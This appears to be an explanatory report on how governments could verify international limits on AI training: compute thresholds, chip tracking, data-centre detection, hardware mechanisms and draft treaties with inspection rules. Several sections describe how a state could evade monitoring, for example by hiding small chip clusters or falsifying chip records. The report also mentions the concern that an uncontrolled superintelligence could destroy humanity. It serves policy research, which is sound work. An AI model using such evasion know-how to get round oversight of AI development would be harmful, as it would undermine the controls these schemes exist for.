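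According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), this happens during brief "policy windows". A crisis can open one, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea and look for a chance to get it adopted. They may be visible lobbyists or little-known researchers.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that specialists may have to produce solutions before politicians pay attention. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, and most windows close before anyone can use them. According to a summary of Kingdon's work by the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a window can also close because a crisis passes, an important person leaves or no single alternative emerges.

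This fits 2023 fairly well. ChatGPT had made people worry about AI, and a Senate hearing and an international summit gave politicians reasons to act. But the people calling for an international body disagreed about which institution to copy, and there was no tested inspection procedure to write into a treaty. By November governments had settled on a scientific report, which they already knew how to organise.

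Kingdon's theory was about one country, whereas a treaty needs the right conditions in several at once, and the theory is easy to fit to events afterwards. A tested inspection method might have changed nothing in 2023 if the US and Chinese governments did not want limits on AI. But without such a method, even willing governments would have had to start with years of research. Baker's advice to build a small system early and expand it when the political will appeared follows much the same reasoning as Kingdon's theory.

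### The threshold that became a rule

A requirement to report large training runs was much easier to adopt. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated compute for GPT-4. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for biological models, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) shows how specific such a rule could be. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. The companies would also have to bar foreign resellers from offering their services without reporting such customers.

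Until the Secretary chose other criteria, this part of the order covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster housed in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100s would provide that speed in the number format common in training. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would need about a month to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

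These numbers left a gap. A customer could have performed the same 10²⁶ operations by running 40,000 H100s for about ten weeks, on a cluster too small to meet the criteria. The Secretary could have closed the gap by revising the criteria, so the government did not have to get the numbers right before it acted.

The order succeeded where the international proposals had failed largely because it required much less, and nobody had to inspect chips or decide whether a transcript was genuine. Cloud companies already measured how much computing power their customers used. The President could act under his existing emergency economic powers, without a new law or another government's consent.

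The cloud rules offered a little verification, because companies would report on their customers instead of on themselves. The rules would not have applied to a foreign government that trained models in its own data centres, the case an international agreement would most need to cover. The order lasted only 15 months, according to Longterm Wiki. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and did not need any other country's agreement to do so.

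## Verification plans drawn up in 2024 and 2025

While the United States introduced and then dropped its reporting rule, a small group of researchers worked on the harder problem of how one government could check another. They published four long reports between August 2024 and July 2025. The earliest described verification methods one at a time. In the two from 2025, the researchers tried to combine these methods into systems that would still work if a government defeated one part.

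### Whose permission a verifier needs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) described ten ways to detect an unauthorised training run or data centre, and sorted them by the access a verifier would need.

| Whose cooperation the method needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | Satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records, financial records |
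| The country under suspicion | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Chip manufacturers | Automatic tracking of a chip's location, automatic reports of forbidden use |

A government could use the five methods in the top row before signing any treaty, and all five have precedents in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million. Economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth to check whether officials were exaggerating. A similar comparison might expose a data centre that uses far more power than its owner's declaration would explain. But these methods mostly show that a large site exists or that someone is buying many chips, and reveal little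 about what the chips compute.

Wasil and colleagues gave an example of how a government might evade each of these five methods. They argued that several imperfect methods together would leave fewer gaps than any one of them, which is true only if the methods don't all miss the same evasions. A country that made its own chips, for instance, would leave little trace in either customs records or international payments.

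The three groups also depend on each other. According to a note on one of the paper's diagrams, inspectors visiting a data centre probably could not detect a forbidden training run unless the chips there logged their own activity.

### Using access instead of technology

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a longer survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. It gave rough estimates of how feasible various methods were and how long they would take to develop. Its scenario was the United States and China checking each other, with both able to spend heavily on cheating. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a verifier needs to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do.

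Scher and Thiergart judged that the "vast majority" of the methods would need years of research before anyone could use them, but argued that a government could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors see more. To locate chips, for example, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed.

The high-tech alternative would spare them most of these visits. Servers in several known places would send signals to a chip, and the delay before each reply would show the farthest the chip could be from that server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key,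 another machine could reply in the chip's place, so chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method.

Checking that a known data centre isn't doing a large training run is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggested "compute accounting", in which the owner keeps a register of every job, the verifier checks it, and the two work out whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. The accounting has to be very precise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 90 per cent of them, the other 720,000 are still enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed.

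They were more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up very little space. A link with a limit of 10 megabytes a second could carry about two million tokens a second. To train a model together, many groups would have to share their changes to the parameters. For a model the size of GPT-3, one full set of changes at two bytes per parameter is 350 gigabytes, which would take almost ten hours to send over that link. A training run has many thousands of steps.

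This method needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. It would not stop a group from training a model by itself, but 128 H100s would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress in distributed training is the greater threat because it lets distant chips work together while exchanging less data.

Scher and Thiergart also considered how one country could test another's models. Each side would need to know that the model under test was the one in use, and neither would want to reveal its secrets. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program approved by both sides while hiding the data from both, although a determined government might be able to break the protection. Even a secure test would be useful only if it asked the right questions, and the science of testing models was still at an early stage.

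### Baker's six layers

In July 2025 Mauricio Baker, who had studied nuclear inspections in 2023, and four co-authors published a design for a whole verification system. Three of the five, including Baker, worked at the research institute RAND. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, and covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

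Baker and colleagues began with what a verifier would have to establish:

- that declared jobs ran as the owner described them
- that those jobs followed the rules
- that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs
- that there were no hidden data centres, or large scattered stocks of chips, that someone could use for a violation

If all four are true, no large violation has taken place, unless it was made up of smaller violations of several kinds. Baker and colleagues suggested stricter thresholds to allow for that. They then proposed six "layers", each of which should in principle handle all four tasks.

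| Layer | What the verifier would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip used | Flaws in the chip, or a manufacturer the verifier does not trust |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | The best taps require redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Whether power use and other physical traces match the declared jobs | Imprecise measurements |
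| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | A small and loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | Hard for other countries to confirm |

The features inside the chip would give the clearest view. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of each job. Confidential Computing lets several parties submit encrypted data that only an agreed program can read. The UK AI Security Institute had already piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to test a model without exposing it.

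But a verifier who suspects the owner, the chipmaker and the government of working together has a harder problem than a company that wants to train its own model safely. Baker and colleagues reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

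The taps and sensors are useful because they do not rely on the chip's own report. If a hidden flaw in a chip let its owner falsify the record, a tap might still pick up data that did not fit the declared job, and a power meter might show that the chips were working harder than the job required. Both governments could examine the design of these devices and take apart a random sample to check that nobody had added anything. Taps would show little if the chips encrypted their data and the owner kept the key.

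Power readings alone cannot confirm that a declared job is genuine, so Baker and colleagues combined the sensors with Shavit's idea of rerunning short segments of a job on a trusted cluster. They also extended that idea from training to inference. Even so, they expected taps and sensors to suit agreements that could tolerate a fairly small amount of unexplained computing.

The remaining layers rely on people. A state that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need engineers to do it, and any of them might tell the verifier. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggested regular meetings between employees and the verifier, because a promise of protection does little for employees who cannot reach an inspector. They warned that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs,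 which would leave fewer possible witnesses.

### How much protection six layers give

A government that wants to cheat will look for the method that the verifier is least likely to detect. Suppose the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The government will build the hidden data centre, and more sensors at the declared sites would not raise its 30 per cent risk of getting caught.

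Extra layers do help if they cover the weak task. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of revealing the hidden data centre, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

Baker and colleagues called their layers "largely independent". That seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less convincing for the three layers that rely on people. A state that used a small, carefully chosen and closely watched team would weaken all three at once, so together they may provide less protection than the formula suggests.

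Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly soon, because other fields already use them. But the paper expected the three technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers had made substantial progress on a list of problems.

For the chips, engineers would need to develop secure designs that outsiders could examine, persuade manufacturers to adopt them, and find a way to check finished chips against those designs. For the taps, they would need the devices themselves and software to determine from the data passing between chips whether a cluster had run only the declared job. For the sensors, they would need reliable estimates of how much power each kind of job should use, tests for forged training records, and tamper-resistant server cases. Someone would also need to build the trusted clusters.

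Baker and colleagues list the steps in this work but do not say how many years they would take. Researchers would build prototypes and try them in pilot programmes. Factories would mass-produce them only after skilled attackers, such as intelligence agencies, had tried to break them. Sensors or taps precise enough for a strict agreement might have to go on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

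In early 2025 most of the problems on the list received little or no attention. Security researchers usually assume that they can trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud company, and few had studied cases where all of them might be cheating together. Funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices and expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for hardware research in 2025. The IAEA's yearly budget for nuclear verification was more than ten times these sums.

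### The Oxford plan

Also in July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and 25 colleagues. The study examines how governments might verify several possible agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, so that its conclusions do not depend on either turning out well.

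According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need large investments in new equipment. This sounds more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart's view that years of research are needed, but both can be right, because engineers may know in principle how to build a device and still need years to design it, test it against attackers and install it.

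In one scheme from the Oxford paper *Verification for International AI Governance*, governments would install simple devices in data centres solely for verification. They would also build a data centre that each side had checked for itself, where they could analyse the results without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues' taps, sensors and trusted clusters would do much the same jobs, but their plan puts more weight on having several ways to catch the same violation, while the Oxford scheme concentrates on infrastructure that both sides could trust.

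Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about rules for mobile devices such as weapons, where they expected severe political obstacles. That fits the earlier difficulty of proving which software a drone is running.

The similarity between the plans is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports from July 2025, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford study as well as his own. This small group of specialists may be right, but they have probably overlooked some of the same things.

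### Hardware fitted around the chip

Scher and Thiergart discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a mechanism that James Petrie and others designed, as do Baker and colleagues. A separate secure processor sits beside the AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. A protective case could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

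This could solve two problems that Shavit had left open. Owners could fit some versions to chips they already had, and a verifier would not have to trust the chipmaker's own security features. Two suspicious governments could probably agree more easily on one small, purpose-built processor than on every part of a complex Nvidia chip.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, so it might have been ready by the end of 2026 if work had begun at once. Factories would then have to produce it in large numbers. Baker and colleagues pointed out that the strongest taps would have to reach connections built into the same package as the AI chip, which would require the chip's manufacturer to change the design.

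Early FlexHEG proposals emphasised servers that would block prohibited jobs. A verifier would have less need to search for violations, since even a hidden server could not run such a job. However, whoever controlled the blocking mechanism might use it to shut down another country's data centres during a dispute. The designers suggested requiring several parties to approve any such action. A government would still have to believe that none of the others had a secret way around that requirement, so it might more readily accept a device that only records activity.

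### Chip location in American law

Of these ideas, the Chip Security Act, a US bill to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China, has come closest to becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). A week before the vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

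The Senate bill had stricter technical requirements. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, within 180 days chips would need built-in location verification before a company could export them. The Commerce Department would also have to study ways to prevent tampering and to verify what chips were computing, which would have been directly useful for a treaty.

The House committee's version gave the government a year and more choice about the method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option and location signals as another. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming. This is a good point, and Shavit's calculations assumed random checks for the same reason.

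Chip companies opposed the bill. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

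Location features could also give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The risk depends on the verification method, since an inspector counting chips adds no software to them.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last congressional leader whose consent the act needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released the text or passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

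The act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Eastland reported that Nvidia, without waiting for the vote, would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for US government audits.

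If the act passes, it will test location tracking on a large scale against smugglers with a strong motive to defeat it. But it would give the United States the locations of exported chips only, and would give China no information about chips inside America. A treaty between the two countries would need a system that both could inspect.

Congress has also considered a small version of the whistleblower layer. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

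### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, examined when plans like these would stop working. They compared eight proposals, including the four reports from 2024 and 2025, and divided verification into watching known chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. The proposals focused most on known chips.

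Koopmanschap and Barten expected that governments could monitor known chips even if the threshold fell. Inspectors could combine cameras, sensors and repeated jobs, and if doubts remained, they could have the owner cut the power. This is technically sound, but shutting down a data centre to prove that it is not training a model would be very expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten left political and commercial objections out of their analysis.

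New chips should also be fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest features. Governments could keep a chip directory like the one Shavit proposed and, as a last resort, halt production.

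Hidden chips would be the system's first point of failure. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. About 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought further work could trace many of these, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

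This does not mean that anyone is hiding a million chips, since Epoch AI used public information and intelligence agencies may know much more. But records of who owns the chips do not establish where they are. Epoch AI had identified the data centres that housed just 15 per cent of the total, though its project looked only for very large sites.

Satellites can find some of the rest. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. In one study, an image classifier found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 MW, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledged that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis, and that someone with better images or more time might find smaller sites.

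Records of electricity use become less helpful at about the same point. By one estimate, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023, few enough to investigate individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power. All these figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they thought one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

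### What a 10 MW data centre can do

At 40 per cent of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10,000 H100s would together perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

The same calculation gives the times for other sizes, if the chips work together equally well.

| H100s | Approximate power | Appearance from above | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
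|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for an ordinary building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10 months | 79 years |

A missed data centre matters more if the agreement sets a lower compute limit, and published proposals have suggested limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would need most of a year to exceed a limit of 10²⁶, which would allow time to detect it through satellites, spies or whistleblowers, but only about three days to exceed 10²⁴. Even a site of 1,000 H100s, well below the size that satellites can reliably find, would exceed the lower limit in about a month. Several small sites could also divide a run between them, which is why Scher and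 Thiergart thought that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Each time a treaty lowered its limit to keep up with better algorithms, it would also have to cover smaller sites, which are harder to find.

The six layers are weak against chips hidden before the agreement began. Sensors and taps work only in data centres the verifier already knows about, and building locks into new chips does nothing about old chips without them. Baker and colleagues considered satellite images too easy to evade to count as a layer. To find a hidden stock, a verifier would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, the three layers most likely to fail together.

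If every chip made after a certain date is tracked to a monitored site, the verifier has to search only for older chips, which gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones. Scher and Thiergart also preferred following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings, partly because these may be hard to detect and distant sites can increasingly train a model together. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that better tracking would make the search easier, and warned against putting all the research money into detection, where progress may be slower. More than 20 million advanced chips already exist, and every year of production before tracking begins adds to the number governments would have to find.

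## Draft treaties and what inspectors would check under them

Sensors, chip registers and location checks help a government only if an agreement sets rules for inspectors to check and gives them the right to enter sites. In 2023 a few people outside government were drafting such agreements. Governments were negotiating a treaty on AI, but it dealt with a different problem.

### Treaty texts in 2023

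The governments' treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Whittaker, in *An international AI Treaty?*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, described it as the intended first legally binding international convention on AI, which Britain and the United States could also sign. It opened for signature in September 2024 and concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country appoints its own overseers and reports on its own progress to a conference of the members. The convention has no international inspectors, sets no limit on training runs and leaves out national defence, so it would be little help to a government that suspected a rival of secretly training a large model.

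The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, wanted something closer to the nuclear system. They encouraged governments to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty setting up a new agency. Because the commission is the UN's body of legal experts, its draft would have been an official text.

Other supporters of a treaty published an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, as the Bletchley summit approached. Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* carried the press release, and Loppukilpailija (2023) posted the letter on LessWrong on 1 November, the day the summit opened. The signatories wanted compute thresholds that would fall over time, a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, access for everyone to models within safe limits, and a commission to monitor compliance.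 Their one-sentence description of the commission did not mention inspections.

Miotti (2023) published a complete draft the same month, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its 14 articles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and from another unofficial proposal of that year, a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture and had co-written the plan for a single international laboratory. His treaty used the same limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, but applied it to possessing and using AI systems as well as developing them, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were using. Developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP would have had to follow safety rules.

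Miotti's draft left most of the verification rules to later negotiation. States would report how many advanced chips they had in large concentrations, and where. They would accept that monitors must be able to check the declared sites and detect secret ones, but would decide later how inspections would work and which agency would carry them out. The most testable duty was an emergency plan, which required each state to demonstrate regularly that it could detect a forbidden training run and stop it before or immediately after it crossed the limit.

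The definitions also had a gap. Miotti defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers train large models mostly with 16-bit or smaller numbers. Read literally, the limit might not have counted most of the operations in a modern training run.

The draft treaty that governments were negotiating in 2023 did not provide for inspections. Another draft would have limited AI training, but it included no inspection procedure and no government supported it.

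### A draft with inspectors in it

Two years later, four researchers at MIRI wrote a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, potentially for decades. The researchers believe that artificial superintelligence could kill everyone if anyone builds it before people know how to control it. They call their numbers best guesses and leave many technical details to annexes that negotiators would write.

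The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so Scher and colleagues added a presumption. If someone develops AI without authorisation and beyond the agreed limits, the other members may assume that the developer is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to prove that a developer broke a limit, much as the IAEA looks for missing plutonium without having to find a bomb.

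| Subject | Main rule | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval needed above 10²² | Code, data and expected compute before the run, and saved copies of the model |
| Further training of existing models | None above 10²³ FLOP | The same, for runs above 10²² |
| Chips | Any group larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be at a declared site | The chips against a register, and every transfer or destruction |
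| Chip production | Tracking from the factory to the data centre | Factories, sales and installation |
| Chip use | Continuous monitoring, or no use at all | Workloads, power and network traffic, or proof that the chips are off |
| Research | No work that advances general-purpose AI or weakens verification | Researchers' activities, through interviews, auditors and whistleblowers |
| Suspected sites | Access within 24 hours | Undeclared chips or forbidden work |

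### Approval for training runs

The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have prohibited runs of a size that companies were already doing in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit below what frontier models used to account for improvements in algorithms.

By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models, since nobody could recall every copy, but caps further training at 10²³ FLOP. This is more realistic than Miotti's ban on possession. The draft also closes the gap in his definition by having inspectors count total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

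Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would give the coalition's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, or let the body's staff examine them on site. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

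This would affect even small developers. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a French university with one small cluster might need a Chinese official's signature before it could train a model. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Registering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place, worked together on a job, or were in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second. The country would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

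Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would still count as a working one until the body certified its destruction, so that an owner could not declare chips broken and then use them elsewhere. Inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours.

Owners would keep their chips, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they were.

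Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s so that unmonitored chips would be too slow to matter. If each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit format and achieves half of that in practice, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so few private individuals would be affected. But 16 of these chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to detect, and Scher and colleagues thought that even clusters of just under 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, the register would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting, police work and informants.

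A country that wanted to cheat could help its own companies hide chips, and 120 days seems very short for a search that depends on that country's police. The drafters suggest a staged alternative, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30. These deadlines would match what inspectors can find at each stage, but would give states more time to hide the smaller sites.

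New chips would be easier to track. Monitors would follow them from the factories that make the processors and memory through testing, assembly and sale. A factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap the number produced each year, so that no country could build up a large stock, leave the agreement and race ahead.

### Chips that nobody can verify

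Article VII covers how inspectors can tell what a declared chip is doing, a question that had no answer in 2023. It allows on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, features inside the chips, and repeats of declared jobs. The technical body would choose among these methods, which are the same ones in the earlier verification plans.

If the body decides that the available methods cannot rule out forbidden work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. This is probably the draft's most important provision for verification, because it lets an agreement start before the technology is ready. Owners lose the use of their chips when there is doubt, so they have a reason to help develop better methods. The IAEA has no such power and can only report the problem when it cannot verify something.

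The rule could be extremely expensive. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that security features good enough for suspicious governments would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Until then, inspectors would have to work inside data centres or rely on cruder limits, such as slow connections between chips.

Military and intelligence sites would get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Governments would be unlikely to sign without a concession like this, though the drafters admit that other members might find it unfair. These are also the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

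Article VII mainly separates training from inference, which creates another problem if a finished model can do AI research. Inspectors would then also have to find out what the model is working on, which Scher and colleagues considered much harder to check than whether someone is training a new model. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running.

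### Two governments and two vetoes

The coalition would have an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately lower a compute threshold or the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster, which would be much faster than renegotiating a treaty. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either council member could veto anything the technical body did.

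Any member of the coalition could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information. Once the council approved the request, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Until then, officials could watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the country that made the request would have to accept the inspectors. No country would have to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

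In twenty-four hours, an operator could erase files or stop a job, but could hardly empty a data centre while someone searches the lorries. Erased files and stopped jobs may not matter at an undeclared site, because having more than 16 H100-equivalents there is already a violation, which inspectors could prove by counting the chips. At a declared site, inspectors would depend on the monitoring already in place when they arrived.

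The weak point is that the council must approve inspections by consensus. The draft makes no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty gives a suspected state no right to refuse, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The draft would therefore be weaker than the convention in the two countries that matter most, although no member of the convention has ever used its procedure.

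The drafters' main safeguard is that each of the two powers would also run its own verification effort, using its intelligence agencies. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensors. A veto would leave the other side without proof, but it would presumably make that side very suspicious, and that side could respond with sanctions or by leaving the treaty.

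The technical body would also have to give Washington and Beijing everything it learned, unfiltered. Another article provides strict protection for training code and data. The two rules seem hard to reconcile if the body received an American company's code, since it would have to share that code with Beijing.

### Checking what researchers do

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to train a model by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could do that in a week. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the compute needed to train it, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites.

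This is much harder to verify than the number of chips. In his 2026 paper, Scher listed 28 possible measures, five of which he did not consider verification in the usual sense. Eight are for secret projects, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve are for organisations known to have the relevant skills. Inspectors might station auditors at these organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at American nuclear power plants since 1978, or have an AI system read all the code and report only suspected violations. Five measures would use monitoring of declared chips, and three would prevent the spread of algorithms, data and AI models that can do research. Some measures are far from ready, and Scher acknowledged that others might prove undesirable.

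The number of people to watch is fairly small. The 2025 draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and Scher thought tens of thousands was a reasonable estimate for everyone who would need watching. He expected a legal ban to cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, because most researchers would not risk prison and investors would leave, though he called this estimate speculative.

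The equipment is a bigger problem. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out around half of the methods on less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. The draft allows anyone to own twice that many without monitoring, and Scher knew of no way to find every cluster of that size. There is some protection because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wanted to be sure would need more chips and would be easier to notice.

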